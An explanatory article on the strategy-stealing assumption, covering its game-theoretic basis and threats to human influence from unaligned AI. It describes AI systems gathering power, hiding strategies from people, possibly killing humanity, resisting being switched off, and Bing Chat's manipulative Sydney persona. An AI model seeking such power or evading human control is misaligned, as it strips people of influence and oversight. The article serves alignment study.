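# The strategy-stealing assumption: can humans with aligned AI keep their share of influence?

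## What the strategy-stealing assumption says

The strategy-stealing assumption is roughly the claim that whatever an artificial intelligence (AI) with its own goals could do to gain influence over the distant future, a group of people with similar means could do too. Paul Christiano, who ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021), gave the idea its name and its standard example in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019).

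Christiano imagined that unaligned AI (AI whose goals no human group chose) controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources then go to things humans like. Suppose the humans split into 99 groups, each with 1% of the world's resources, the same share as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, the hundred competitors differ only in what they want. By symmetry, each should expect to end up with 1% of the total, so the humans together should expect 99%. Christiano took this argument from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, where she proved a version of it for a class of simple games.

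"Expect" has its statistical meaning here, an average over the ways things might go. One side could end up with everything and the 99% figure would still hold, as long as the humans had a 99% chance of being that side.

The argument depends on the humans gaining influence as effectively as the AI does. Christiano called this the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to shape the long-run future, "there is an analogous strategy that a similarly-sized group of ..." to obtain "a similar amount of flexible influence over the future".

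### The terms

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano called an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. The definition is about motive, so an aligned AI can still make mistakes. It might buy apples because it thinks its user likes them, when the user prefers oranges, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Alignment is also relative to a person, so an AI aligned with one person may be working against another.

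In the 1% example, an unaligned AI competes with humans for resources to pursue some goal of its own. The usual illustration is an AI that tries to fill the universe with paperclips.

"Humans" in the example has to mean humans with aligned AI working for them, since people alone could hardly match the planning of a very capable machine. Alignment in the 2018 sense is not enough, because an aligned AI can still be less capable than an unaligned one. So the 99 groups need AI that is both aligned and about as capable as unaligned AI.

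The assumption's starting point is fairly optimistic. Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's post, thought that humans who had solved alignment, held 99% of the resources and weren't fighting among themselves would probably keep at least 99%. He was puzzled about how the world would get into that position. He usually worried about scenarios where people fail to solve alignment and deploy unaligned AI anyway, and in those he expected the unaligned AI to end up with most of the resources. He suggested that a world where unaligned AI holds only 1% could arise if people had mostly solved alignment and someone then built an unaligned system by accident or out of malice.

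Resources include money and materials. They may also include strategic locations, reputations and technologies with long lead times, which Wei Dai wanted to count when he questioned Christiano in the comments. A group's share is the fraction of all flexible influence that it holds, not the absolute amount. If a war halved the total and humans still held 99% of it, their share would be unchanged.

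The long run here is much longer than in ordinary use. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute, contrasts the five or ten years that pundits call "long-term" with the billion years for which the Earth might stay habitable and the trillions of years before the last conventional stars form. Christiano was thinking on that scale, about who eventually decides what happens to the resources of distant stars.

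Christiano used "flexible influence" to mean influence whose holders can decide later what to do with it. He required flexibility because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. The paperclip AI already knows what it wants, so it can judge every acquisition by the number of paperclips it will eventually yield, and it loses nothing by committing early. People who committed now to a particular plan for the next billion years would very likely regret it, so they need influence that keeps its value while they think.

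If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, aligned AI doesn't have to be better than unaligned AI, because any plan that works for an unaligned AI's fixed goal has a counterpart that works about as well for people who want to keep their choice of goals open. Shah observed that one might expect aligned AI to need to be better, since unaligned AI has a single goal to pursue while aligned AI serves people who are still making up their minds.

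### The argument step by step

Christiano didn't number his premises, but the reasoning comes apart as follows.

1. The long-run outcome depends mostly on how much weight each set of preferences carries.
2. Preferences get their weight mostly from resources that are useful for any goal.
3. Humans can gather those resources as effectively as an unaligned AI that starts with the same amount.
4. So shares are preserved: humans who begin with 99% end with about 99%.

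Christiano's argument for the first premise starts from the present, when many people with different preferences hold different kinds of influence. The long-term outcome depends, roughly, on how much influence each preference has and on which outcomes are possible. He doubted that anything people do now will much change what is possible, because that depends mostly on facts about distant stars. Settling space sooner would bring more resources within reach, but present decisions might move the date of settlement by only decades, while astronomical events take place over billions of years. He made an exception for extinction, which would reduce the influence of human preferences to zero.

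Christiano also expected groups with diverse preferences to eventually approach efficient outcomes, meaning outcomes that can't be changed in a way everyone would prefer. If they do, their relative weight affects which efficient outcome they settle on. He conceded that it isn't obvious they will approach efficiency, since bargaining can fail. Dai replied that this expectation sounded the same as saying coordination is easy, at least in the long run, when it could turn out to be hard.

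Christiano's earlier post, *Why might the future be good?* (2013), describes two ways the future might go well: self-interested people could bargain their way to a good world, or altruistic people could use their influence to create one. Both depend on people with suitable values having enough influence to affect the outcome, and the 2019 argument is about that influence.

The second premise is easiest to see with money. A dollar buys the same things for a paperclip maximiser as for a charity. If an unaligned AI finds a profitable line of business, an aligned AI can pursue it in the same way, and the only difference is who gets the profits. Christiano thought that most kinds of resource gathering are like this. The premise is weaker where influence comes from something else. He imagined a parliament with obscure rules, in which a clever manoeuvre advances one set of values and opponents have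 no equivalent move. Their only remedy is to keep open the option of setting up a different parliament whose rules don't favour anyone's values. Even then, he was unsure whether copying would work.

The third premise is the strategy-stealing assumption itself, which applies to groups of similar size. Christiano gave the example of working preferentially with people who share one's values. Others can adopt that strategy, but they will benefit as much only if their own values are just as common. So a majority can steal strategies from a minority, but the reverse isn't generally true. The humans in the example are the majority. If the percentages were reversed, the argument would show at most that they could keep their 1%, and perhaps not even that.

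The word "stealing" is slightly misleading. Dai at first took it to mean that the aligned AI watches its rival and imitates it, and he objected that an unaligned AI might follow a long-term strategy that the aligned AI can't observe or understand. Christiano answered that he meant the aligned AI would use whatever procedure the unaligned AI used to find its strategy, not literally copy it. The name comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using one that the other player could have used. Dai suggested "strategy matching", which is arguably a better name, but it didn't catch on.

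Dai also asked how an aligned AI of the kind Christiano wanted to build could run the same procedure as an unaligned AI, since the unaligned AI plans towards a specific final goal and the aligned AI has no such goal. Christiano replied that the assumption is supposed to cover this case. It holds that whenever there is a good plan for shaping the far future towards some fixed end, there is a matching plan for gaining influence that stays flexible. The aligned AI looks for a strategy that is good for its user. Even if it understands nothing about that user, it should do at least as well as if it looked for a strategy that would help with many different long-term goals. This reply restates the assumption more clearly but doesn't show that a matching plan always exists. Christiano acknowledged in his post that he had no clean argument for strategy-stealing. He thought it plausible enough to treat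 as a default, and said that anyone who found enough ways for it to fail might eventually stop doing so.

The word "assumption" also caused confusion. Christiano meant something granted for the sake of argument, so that he could say a given AI design would lead to an acceptable outcome if strategy-stealing holds. Dai noticed that people, himself included, were also using the phrase for the research goal of making the assumption true. He also saw people move from the claim that humans can capture a similar amount of influence to the stronger claim that capturing it would lead to a good future. Christiano's definition covers only influence, so the assumption could hold even if humans kept their 99% and then wasted it.

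### Where the argument could fail

Most of Christiano's post is a list of eleven ways in which the assumption could break down. The names in the table are his.

| | Possible failure | In short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI alignment | People can build smart AI but not aligned AI |
| 2 | Value drift over generations | Later generations want different things |
| 3 | Other alignment problems | Institutions come to serve ends of their own |
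| 4 | Human fragility | People have to stay alive, and an AI can threaten them |
| 5 | Persuasion as fragility | Manipulating a person redirects that person's AI |
| 6 | Asymmetric persuasion | Some values are easier to argue people into |
| 7 | Value-sensitive bargaining | A minority can make threats that a majority can't |
| 8 | Recklessness | Those who don't mind ruin can take bigger risks |
| 9 | Short-term unity and coordination | Simple, explicit values make it easier to join forces |
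| 10 | Weird stuff with simulations | Influence may also run through simulated civilisations |
| 11 | Other preferences | Humans spend on things besides long-run influence |

Christiano thought the first was the most important. He set aside the tenth, simulations, because it seemed unlikely to be a large part of human influence and didn't obviously break the argument. Lukas Finnveden later sorted most of the others into three groups in a comment. He thought some arise because certain goals make influence easier to gather, some because the real contest isn't zero-sum, so a player can threaten to destroy value outright, and the rest because humans care about more than flexible influence.

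Christiano went through eleven possible failures and concluded that strategy-stealing "isn't really true". He still considered it "a good enough approximation that we can basically act as if it's true", while treating the possible failures as risks to examine one at a time. He expected several of them to set humans back somewhat without changing the overall conclusion, though he said more than once that he wasn't confident.

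Most of the readers who put a probability on this verdict disagreed with it. *Credence polls for 26 claims from the 2019 review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked readers how likely they thought claims from that year's writing were. Twenty-three people answered the question about Christiano's approximation, with answers from 5% to 75% and a median of 28%. Only four went above 50%. The poll is weak evidence, because according to its introduction the claims are less crisply defined than proper forecasting questions, and two people who agreed on every fact could still disagree about what acting "as if it's true" allows. The idea has stayed in use, and Joe Carlsmith built part of a later talk on the competitiveness of good values around the ways it fails.

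Christiano added that a large coalition doesn't have to match everything a minority does, because a majority can stop the minority from doing something bad. It might, for instance, tax those who save everything for the far future, or agree to crush unscrupulous competitors. On this view, copying is a fallback, and 99% of the resources might bring more than 99% of the influence. But stopping someone takes cooperation that copying doesn't. The 99 groups in the original argument can each keep their share by acting alone, whereas to shut down an unaligned AI, enough of them have to agree that it is dangerous and act together.

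## The game theory behind it

John Nash came up with the strategy-stealing argument in the 1940s to show that the first player can always win at Hex, a board game about joining two sides of the board. He didn't publish it, and according to the mathematician József Beck, it first appeared in print in a 1963 paper on tic-tac-toe by Alfred Hales and Robert Jewett. Christiano's argument about AI relies instead on Taylor's theorem, which is about players who compete for shares of a fixed total. In both proofs, one player uses a rival's strategy, which works only if the game is symmetric.

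### Tic-tac-toe and Hex

Suppose that the second player at tic-tac-toe, who plays O, had a strategy that always wins. Call it S. It gives O a move for every position O can face. The first player could then use S as well:

1. X marks any square, and from then on ignores that mark.
2. O replies. Apart from the ignored mark, X now faces a board with one enemy mark on it, which is what the second player faces at the start of a normal game.
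3. X makes the move that S gives for that position, and keeps following S for the rest of the game.
4. If S ever calls for the square with the ignored mark, X already has it. X marks any other free square instead, and that one becomes the ignored mark.

The extra mark can't hurt X, because it never breaks a line of Xs and it takes a square away from O. S always wins, so X wins. But O has been following S too, so O also wins. Only one player can be first to complete a line, so the second player has no winning strategy.

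In a finite game where neither player hides anything from the other, either one player can force a win or both can force a draw. With a win for O excluded, the first player can at least draw. (Perfect play at tic-tac-toe does end in a draw.)

Hex gives a stronger result because it has no draws. Two players take turns putting stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. Once the board is full, exactly one of them has succeeded, because the only way to block a player's path is with a chain of stones that connects the other two sides. So one of the players must have a winning strategy. The tic-tac-toe proof applies here too, because an extra stone never hurts. It shows that the second player can't have a winning strategy, so the first player must have one.

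The proof doesn't contain that strategy, or even its first move. People usually play Hex on an 11×11 board. By 2013 Jakub Pawlewicz and Ryan Hayward had used computers to solve every opening on the 9×9 board, but only one on the 10×10.

Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, asked whether this gap between knowing that a winning strategy exists and finding it is unavoidable. One of their examples shows why it might be. It starts with any two-player game without draws and adds an opening move in which the first player chooses which side to play. The first player can always win the new game, because one of the two sides has a winning strategy in the old one. But to pick the right side, the player must work out which one that is, and this may be extremely hard.

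That game is rather artificial, so Bodwin and Grossman also looked at simple classes of games to which strategy-stealing applies. One class is symmetric games like Hex, where players take turns claiming pieces of a board and the first to complete a winning set wins. They proved that finding a winning first move in these games is PSPACE-hard, even when draws are impossible. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, and computer scientists widely believe that such problems have no fast general solution. Stefan Reisch had already proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a partly filled Hex board is this hard. Bodwin and Grossman built a symmetric game around two copies of such a board, so that a winning first move in the new game reveals who wins on the old board. A fast method for finding that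 move would therefore solve Reisch's problem too.

Hardness in this sense is about the worst cases, so particular games can be easy. In one game that Bodwin and Grossman mention, players claim lines between points, and every opening move is equally good.

### Chess and Go

The proof works only if both players have the same moves with the same results, so that either player can use the other's strategy. It also requires that an extra move is never a disadvantage.

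Chess doesn't meet the second condition. It has positions, called zugzwang, where every legal move makes things worse, so White can't safely waste a move to take over Black's role. Claude Shannon pointed out in 1950 that letting players pass would fix this. White would play a winning opening move if one existed and otherwise pass. Black would then face the same position and have no winning move either, so White could always get at least a draw. Under the real rules, nobody knows the result of perfect play.

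Go allows passing, so Black, who moves first, could pass on the empty board and take over any winning strategy White had. But since the 1930s White has usually received compensation points for moving second. Black doesn't get those points by passing, so a strategy that wins only because of them would not win for Black. Although the compensation is small compared with the size of the board, it is enough to stop the strategy-stealing proof from working.

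### Taylor's theorem

Tic-tac-toe has two players who take turns, and it can only end in a win, a loss or a draw. Taylor's model is closer to the contest Christiano imagined, in which many players act at the same time and what matters is how much each of them gets.

In a *unit-sum game*, each player picks an action from the same list without seeing what the others pick. Each then receives a share that is never negative, and the shares always add up to one. The game is *symmetric* if swapping two players' actions swaps their shares, so no player has a built-in advantage. A *coalition* is a set of players who choose their actions together. Its *policy* gives the probability of each combination of its members' actions, so they can randomise jointly, for example by all acting on the same coin toss.

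The shares may also depend on some unknown fact about the world, which Taylor called X. She wanted guarantees that would hold whatever X turned out to be. Her reason is clearest in an earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*. In its example, the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, and people disagree about which. Of the solar panels they buy, 60% absorb green light and the rest absorb blue. Taylor's answer was that an AI buying panels for an undecided user should spend 60% of the budget on green-absorbing panels and 40% on blue.

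Suppose everyone else buys 540 green-absorbing panels and 360 blue, and the AI buys 100. If it buys 60 green and 40 blue, its user owns 10% of the useful panels whichever colour the sun turns. If it buys 50 of each, the user's share is 8.5% under a green sun and 12.2% under a blue one. So the AI can protect its user's share without being able to predict the sun's colour, provided it knows what other people are buying. Taylor acknowledged that a user with a firm belief could do better by betting on it, but matching the market leaves an undecided user no worse off. She thought the same approach would work for disagreements about how much the distant future matters or which parts of the universe are best to settle.

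Taylor's Theorem 2 turns this into a general guarantee. Suppose a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than one. Then for any policy the other players adopt, the coalition has a policy that gives it an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever X is.

To prove it, treat everyone outside the majority as a single minority coalition.

1. Split the majority into k − 1 groups, each as large as the minority. There are enough players for this, because the minority makes up at most 1/k of the total. Any players left over can do whatever they like.
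2. Let each group choose its actions independently, using the minority's own policy.
3. The minority and the k − 1 groups copying it are now k groups of equal size with the same policy. Since the game is symmetric, they all have the same expected share.
4. These k equal shares can't add up to more than one, so the minority's expected share is at most 1/k.
5. The majority gets everything the minority doesn't, which is at least (k − 1)/k.

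With 100 players, the guarantee works out like this:

| Majority | Minority | Groups copying the minority | Players left over | Majority's guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 0 | 99% |
| 90 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 90% |
| 70 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 66.7% |
| 60 | 40 | 1 | 20 | 50% |

The first row is Christiano's example, where the theorem guarantees exactly the proportional share. The guarantee falls short of that share by a little over three percentage points in the third row and by ten in the fourth, because some players are left over. Seventy players can form two groups of thirty, but the remaining ten can't carry out a policy that needs thirty people, so they add nothing to the guarantee. The shortfall shrinks quickly as the minority gets smaller. A majority of 97 facing a minority of 3 has one player left over and a guarantee of 32/33, or about 96.97%.

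### Majorities that lose

A follow-up to Taylor's post showed that even the best policy can't always get 60 players their full 60%, so a better proof wouldn't always remove the shortfall. In the counterexample, five players each choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more common colour pays one dollar, and those who chose the less common colour split the money equally.

Two of the players form a coalition, and one picks red while the other picks blue. The other three then lose money as a group whatever they choose, even if they see the coalition's choices first. If all three choose blue, they pay three dollars between them and receive nothing. If two choose blue and one chooses red, the two pay a dollar each and the third collects $1.50, so together they lose 50 cents. The other combinations are the same with the colors swapped.

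Adding one dollar to every player's result and dividing by the new total of five dollars turns this into a unit-sum game. The three players who together lost 50 cents then have $2.50 out of $5, or exactly one half. Theorem 2 guarantees exactly one half to a majority of three out of five, so in this game the guarantee can't be improved. The follow-up extended the game to any number of colours, with each member of the minority choosing a different one, and found that the minority can always hold the majority down to Taylor's figure. With 30 colours, a minority of 30 can take a third from a majority of 70.

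Two of the three players could behave just like the opposing pair and do equally well, but the third would have no partner, and the coalition has to bear that loss. The game is also fairly peculiar, since players do worse for being in the larger group. One reader of the follow-up noticed that divisibility matters, rather than being in the majority. With seven players and two colours, a majority of four can split evenly and beat a minority of three. A minority holding 1% never creates the problem in Taylor's model, because any number of players divides into groups of one. The problem becomes serious only if unaligned AI acts as a single bloc and holds roughly a third of the world's resources.

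Taylor also proved that a majority can sometimes do far better than its proportional share. Her Theorem 1 describes a game in which everyone picks a number from a long list and the players who picked the most popular number split the whole prize. A majority coalition chooses one number at random and all its members play it. Outsiders have to guess that number, so if the list has a thousand numbers, they expect at most a thousandth of the prize, even if they make up 49% of the players. This means no general theorem can guarantee a minority its proportional share. If unaligned AI held most of the world's resources, symmetry alone wouldn't protect what humans had left.

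This trick depends on the majority keeping its number secret, and Taylor noted that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Theorem 2 avoids this problem because each copying group randomises separately, and so needs no more internal secrecy than the minority does.

Buck, Babyak and colleagues (2024) studied a close relative of Taylor's problem in *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker*. In their version, all the players but one gang up on the last in a symmetric zero-sum game. (Adding a constant to everyone's result and rescaling turns a zero-sum game into a unit-sum game, as with the colours.) The coalition can always at least break even, and it typically gains if its members can coordinate each move.

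How much coordination adds depends on the game. In one example, three players each show "one" or "two", and a player who matches neither of the others pays each of them one unit. Two allies who always show the same randomly chosen number win an average of one unit per round from the third player. They lose this advantage if they can only agree on probabilities beforehand and must then choose separately. But if the odd player collects from the other two instead of paying them, the allies can agree that one will always show "one" and the other "two". The third player has to match one of them and lose, so the allies get their full advantage without coordinating during play. Copying in Taylor's sense needs no coordination against a lone opponent. It gets a coalition its proportional share, and anything above that may take more cooperation.

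### From the theorem to AI

Theorem 2 applies to Christiano's example if each player stands for 1% of the world's resources. The AI is then one player and the humans are the other 99, so the theorem gives the humans an expected 99% of whatever the players are competing for. This result holds if the players are equal, the total is fixed, and the humans know the AI's policy. Assuming a fixed total excludes threats and wasteful races, where one side's gain needn't equal the other's loss.

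Equality means that any 1% of the world's resources is as useful to its owner as any other 1%. This isn't literally true. If someone owns the land next to a hydroelectric dam, for example, others can't copy a plan to build a data centre there. Taylor raised this problem herself, noting that the best action depends on facts such as an agent's location. She therefore thought the actions in her model should represent rules for turning an agent's own situation into a plan for gathering resources. A copier would follow a rule like "build where power is cheap" rather than the plan for a particular site. She didn't think it was obvious how to interpret another agent's behaviour as such a rule, and she left the question open. Even with the right rule, the copier may do worse if its own situation is worse, just as Black in Go can copy White's moves but doesn't get White's compensation points.

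Her model also assumes that everyone acts at once. In reality, a small group might watch a large one and then respond, which is different from spying to steal a random number. The rules of rock-paper-scissors are symmetric, but a player who sees the other's hand first can win every round. An unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources would have good reason to hide from the people holding the other 99%, who could hardly hide from it.

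In some games, the majority doesn't need to know the minority's policy. If the number of actions is finite and there's no unknown X, then by John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a side that has a good enough answer to each of its opponent's policies also has a single policy that is good enough against all of them. The majority could in principle work out that policy from the rules of the game. This reasoning fails when there is an unknown X, as in the solar panel example. If everyone else buys only green-absorbing panels, the user keeps a 10% share under a green sun only if the AI has bought only green panels too, and the same goes for blue, so no purchase chosen in advance is safe in both cases. Knowing the minority's policy makes up for not knowing X, but Theorem 2 gives no guarantee to a majority that knows neither.

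*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an essay responding to Christiano's post, gives a more everyday example of the problem. A hedge fund with a million dollars accidentally gives $100,000 to a competitor. If it splits the remaining $900,000 into nine small funds that each invest the way the competitor does, it should keep 90% of the money. But hedge funds guard their methods, so the nine funds can't find out what strategy to copy. The essay treats this as the main obstacle with AI, where people may not even be able to form a concept of what the system is doing.

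Knowing the strategy may not be enough either. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, chose its moves partly by searching through huge numbers of possible continuations. A human player can understand this method and still be unable to use it. Similarly, the small funds might learn that their competitor trains a machine learning model on past prices, but have no engineers who could build one.

A more detailed description of a strategy can partly make up for a lack of skill in the fund copying it, and vice versa. With the competitor's source code and exactly the same data, a fund could run the model without any engineers of its own. A brilliant fund might need only the instruction to "make as much money as possible". In the essay, this gives interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, a purpose, because people who understood an AI's strategies in enough detail could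 use them for their own ends.

Small differences in execution matter more the longer the contest lasts. The essay also gives the example of two investors who start with $50 each. One doubles their money every year and the other triples it. After five years the faster investor has 88% of the combined wealth, and after ten years 98%. Theorem 2 describes a single round, so it doesn't show how a slight inequality between players would build up.

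Christiano's reply to Dai, that what gets copied is the method of finding plans, also applies to hidden strategies. If the unaligned AI discovers a general fact about how to gain influence, an aligned AI that thinks equally well should discover it too. Go shows the difference between copying moves and copying a way of thinking. A beginner playing second can answer each stone with one in the diagonally opposite place, but an opponent can beat this by, for example, fighting for the centre point, which has no opposite. A player who had learned to choose moves as a master does wouldn't have that problem.

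Dai wasn't satisfied and gave the example of playing chess against a superhuman AI. He might know that his opponent was getting the better position and still be unable to stop it, unless he handed every decision to an AI of his own that played purely to win. Christiano's reply assumes that aligned AI can be that good while still serving its users, which is a question about alignment that Taylor's theorem doesn't cover. If it can, the reply answers the objection about secrecy, because the aligned AI can look for a strong plan without observing its rival.

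Another defence is that the assumption only concerns existence. If the AI has a good strategy, then humans have one too, whether or not copying the AI would be a sensible way to find it. This is faithful to the board-game proof, but it has the same drawback. Hex players know that the first player can win, but on a full-sized board they can't use that fact to choose their next move. The AI case is somewhat better, because a strategy that an unaligned AI actually uses is one that some machine has found, whereas Bodwin and Grossman's results are about strategies that perhaps nobody can find in practice. An equally capable machine with the same information should be able to find something comparable. The difficulty returns if the AI found its plan through private information, or if the plan only works from the AI's own position.

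*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021), an essay written under the guidance of the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, argues that the theorems give Christiano's model only weak support, because Theorem 1 concerns one very specific game and Theorem 2 assumes both a coalition of a certain size and prior knowledge of the other players' strategies. The point about Theorem 1 is correct but matters little, since the 99% argument doesn't use that theorem. The size requirement isn't much of a problem either for humans who start with 99%. The knowledge requirement is more serious, because Christiano's way around it relies on aligned AI being as capable as its rival, which neither theorem shows.

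The essay then argues that making the assumption true in practice would be nearly impossible, because it would require solving many other problems first. It still presents the idea as a useful source of intuitions about competition. Success in a game often depends mainly on controlling a single resource, and a good policy for getting that resource may be easy to work out. If the resource were computing power, for instance, both sides would already know that they wanted more of it, so neither would need to steal a strategy.

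## Flexible influence, and whether owning it is enough

Computing power is a good example of what Christiano meant by flexible influence. Its owner can use it to design medicines or paperclip factories, or rent it out while deciding. Other resources are less flexible. The table ranks six resources roughly by how easily their owners can exchange them for others.

| Resource | What its owner can turn it into | What gets in the way |
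|---|---|---|
| Money | Anything for sale | Sellers have to accept it, and governments can tax or freeze it |
| Computing power | Money through rental, knowledge through research | Chips age quickly and need electricity |
| Land | Money, or a site for power stations and data centres | Sales are slow, and nobody can move it |
| Knowledge | Money through products, better chips, better weapons | Buyers can't judge a secret before they hear it, and copies spread |
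| Military force | Land and other property, by seizure | Fighting destroys part of the prize and makes enemies |
| Votes | Laws, and through them control over everything above | Voters can't legally sell them or save them up |

A resource that is easy to exchange isn't always safe to hold. Money is at the top of the table because banks, courts and sellers cooperate with whoever has it. Votes and military force are at the bottom, but they determine whether the courts keep cooperating, so someone who owned most of the world's money and chips could still lose them to a government with an army.

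### Measuring power

Very different goals require the same resources because most plans start with similar steps. A paperclip manufacturer and a hospital both need electricity, land and money, and both need to keep existing. AI researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea into mathematics. They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In their model, an agent moves between the states of a small world, one step at a time. A goal gives each state a score, and the agent tries to collect a high total, with each later step counting for less by a factor γ. To find the power of a state s, they draw goals at random, work out how well a perfect agent starting from s would do on each, and take the average:

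power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [best total achievable from s − score of s]

Subtracting the score of s removes credit for a starting point that the agent didn't choose. The factor in front turns the total into an average score per step.

Suppose each state's score is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single random score. If the agent can move to either of two states and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the better of two scores. With n such states, its power is n/(n + 1), so each extra state adds less power than the one before. States that the agent can't stay in also add less. In one example, the agent can stay where it is or visit a second state every other step, and a very patient agent then has a power of only 7/12.

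These figures depend on which goals go into the average. If the only goal were to reach the dead end, the dead end would have the most power. Turner and colleagues dealt with this by comparing states where one offers a copy of every option the other has, plus more. The state with more options has at least as much power under most ways of weighting the goals. They also proved that in many environments where an agent can be switched off, keeping options open is best for most goals, since an agent that is off has only one future left.

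A state's power is its value averaged over possible goals, so it is close to what the state is worth to people who haven't settled on a goal.

The theory is a limited guide to competition because it describes one agent that always acts perfectly and has no rivals, whereas a share of influence depends on what everyone else holds. A state can also have high power on average but be useless for a particular goal.

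### When power depends on whose it is

Christiano's parliament with obscure rules is a case where influence suits some goals much better than others. Suppose the rules let one committee member block any bill but not pass one. Blocking is very useful to a member who likes the present laws but does little for one who wants to change them, so it adds little power on Turner and colleagues' measure. But if the member can drop an objection in exchange for support on another matter, blocking becomes useful for many goals. How flexible influence is therefore depends partly on how freely people can bargain with it.

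*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, the essay with the hedge fund example, gives a harder case. If every human died, an AI might have more power than before, while humanity would have none. In the formal model's terms, human extinction is a dead end for humans but not for the AI.

The essay focuses on plans that increase an AI's power, because those are the ones that threaten everyone else's share. An AI that turns its 10% of the world's resources into paperclips wastes them but doesn't gain any more. Most plans that increase an AI's power would work for people too, but killing everyone is an exception. For that case, the essay suggests copying the AI's way of thinking instead of its actions, as Christiano suggested to Dai. An aligned AI that was equally good at working out how to kill people could at least foresee the attack and look for a defence, though copying can't guarantee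 that a practical one exists.

### Labour, values and the things valued

A more ordinary worry is that people will have nothing to sell once machines do every job better and more cheaply. In his talk on whether good values can compete, Carlsmith accepted that human labour can't compete in the long run. He put little hope in continued demand for human priests and poets, partly because the customers would have to be people who still have money to spend.

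He didn't think it followed that human values would lose, because he separated three things that usually go together: the labour, the values directing the labour, and what those values are about. Parents might hire a security guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what the parents value, so they don't need to be good at guarding.

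Similarly, everyone might have an AI assistant that earns money for its owner, defends the owner's interests, and hands over the resources for the owner to spend on whatever seems worthwhile. Human labour would play no part in the competition. Carlsmith called this a weird picture with many problems, but thought something in it was worth examining. The strategy-stealing assumption also relies on separating the competition for resources from the choice of how to use them.

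### Gradual disempowerment

The guard works for the parents because they can pay, and because a court will take their side if the guard robs them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) asked what would happen to arrangements like these if economies, states and cultures no longer needed people. They argued that people could permanently lose their influence without any AI plotting against them. The argument has six premises.

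1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, though nothing in their nature guarantees it. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national income and pay for labour about 60%, so people are both the main customers and the main suppliers.
2. People keep these systems on course partly by deliberate action, such as voting, striking and boycotting, and partly because the systems need them. A state that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and skilled workers has reasons to educate them and give them rights. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.
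3. If AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike means little to an employer who can use software instead, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, such as addictive entertainment, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers.
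6. If all the systems drift away from human interests together, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

In the milder possible outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people get richer, but their share of influence falls as AI systems make a growing proportion of the economy's decisions. In the more severe one, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities in a rich economy.

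The paper's most concrete example comes from culture. Ideologies that ruined their followers have tended to disappear with them, which has limited how long harmful ideas last. That limit weakens if machines can keep an idea going. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes slipped into a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models later fell into the same character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues thought the actual harm was small. People also did most of the spreading, so the episode is far from an example of culture continuing without them.

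Kulveit and colleagues concluded that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions won't be enough. If so, Christiano's 99 groups could have aligned AI and still lose their share. But the loss of wages alone wouldn't cause this. If people own the machines, and the machines spend the profits as their owners wish, money moves from workers to owners. This matters greatly for equality among humans, but all of the money still serves somebody's values. Humanity's total share falls only if owners lose control of what they own.

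The paper describes ways this could happen. AI labour may be too fast and complicated for people to supervise, and firms that insist on close supervision may lose business to firms that don't. Some AI systems may effectively own themselves. States have also seized property many times in the past, though they still needed people.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people slowly lose power. This assumption is open to doubt because a slow loss leaves time to react, and people who still have most of their votes and property could stop the process partway. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the pressures reinforce each other. For example, voters might want their governments to protect their jobs, but the companies replacing them would be gaining influence over those governments.

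Christiano's 2019 list of possible failures includes a related worry, that effective institutions may be easier to build around some aims than others. If large groups work much better when they pursue something measurable, society might end up serving whatever is easy to measure. He thought focusing only on the short term would eventually correct itself, since a firm that sacrifices everything to this quarter's profit is unlikely to last. He was more concerned about generalisations of short-term metrics. One example might be recorded profit over the next thousand years. A company pursuing that would be patient enough to compete without doing what anyone wanted.

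Christiano was less worried about this than about AI alignment, and hoped similar principles would help with both. He thought institutions were considerably weaker than people in the relevant sense and would probably remain so for some time. That estimate may depend on institutions being staffed by people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign, so it may not apply to a company staffed by software.

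### What aligned AI could do for its owners

Assistants like the ones Carlsmith described would make gradual disempowerment harder. An assistant could warn its owner that members of a pension fund were losing control of it. It could advise the owner on how to vote, or vote the owner's shares itself, and bargain with other assistants for laws to protect people without jobs. Speed would be less of a problem, because the assistant could read contracts as fast as a company's software wrote them.

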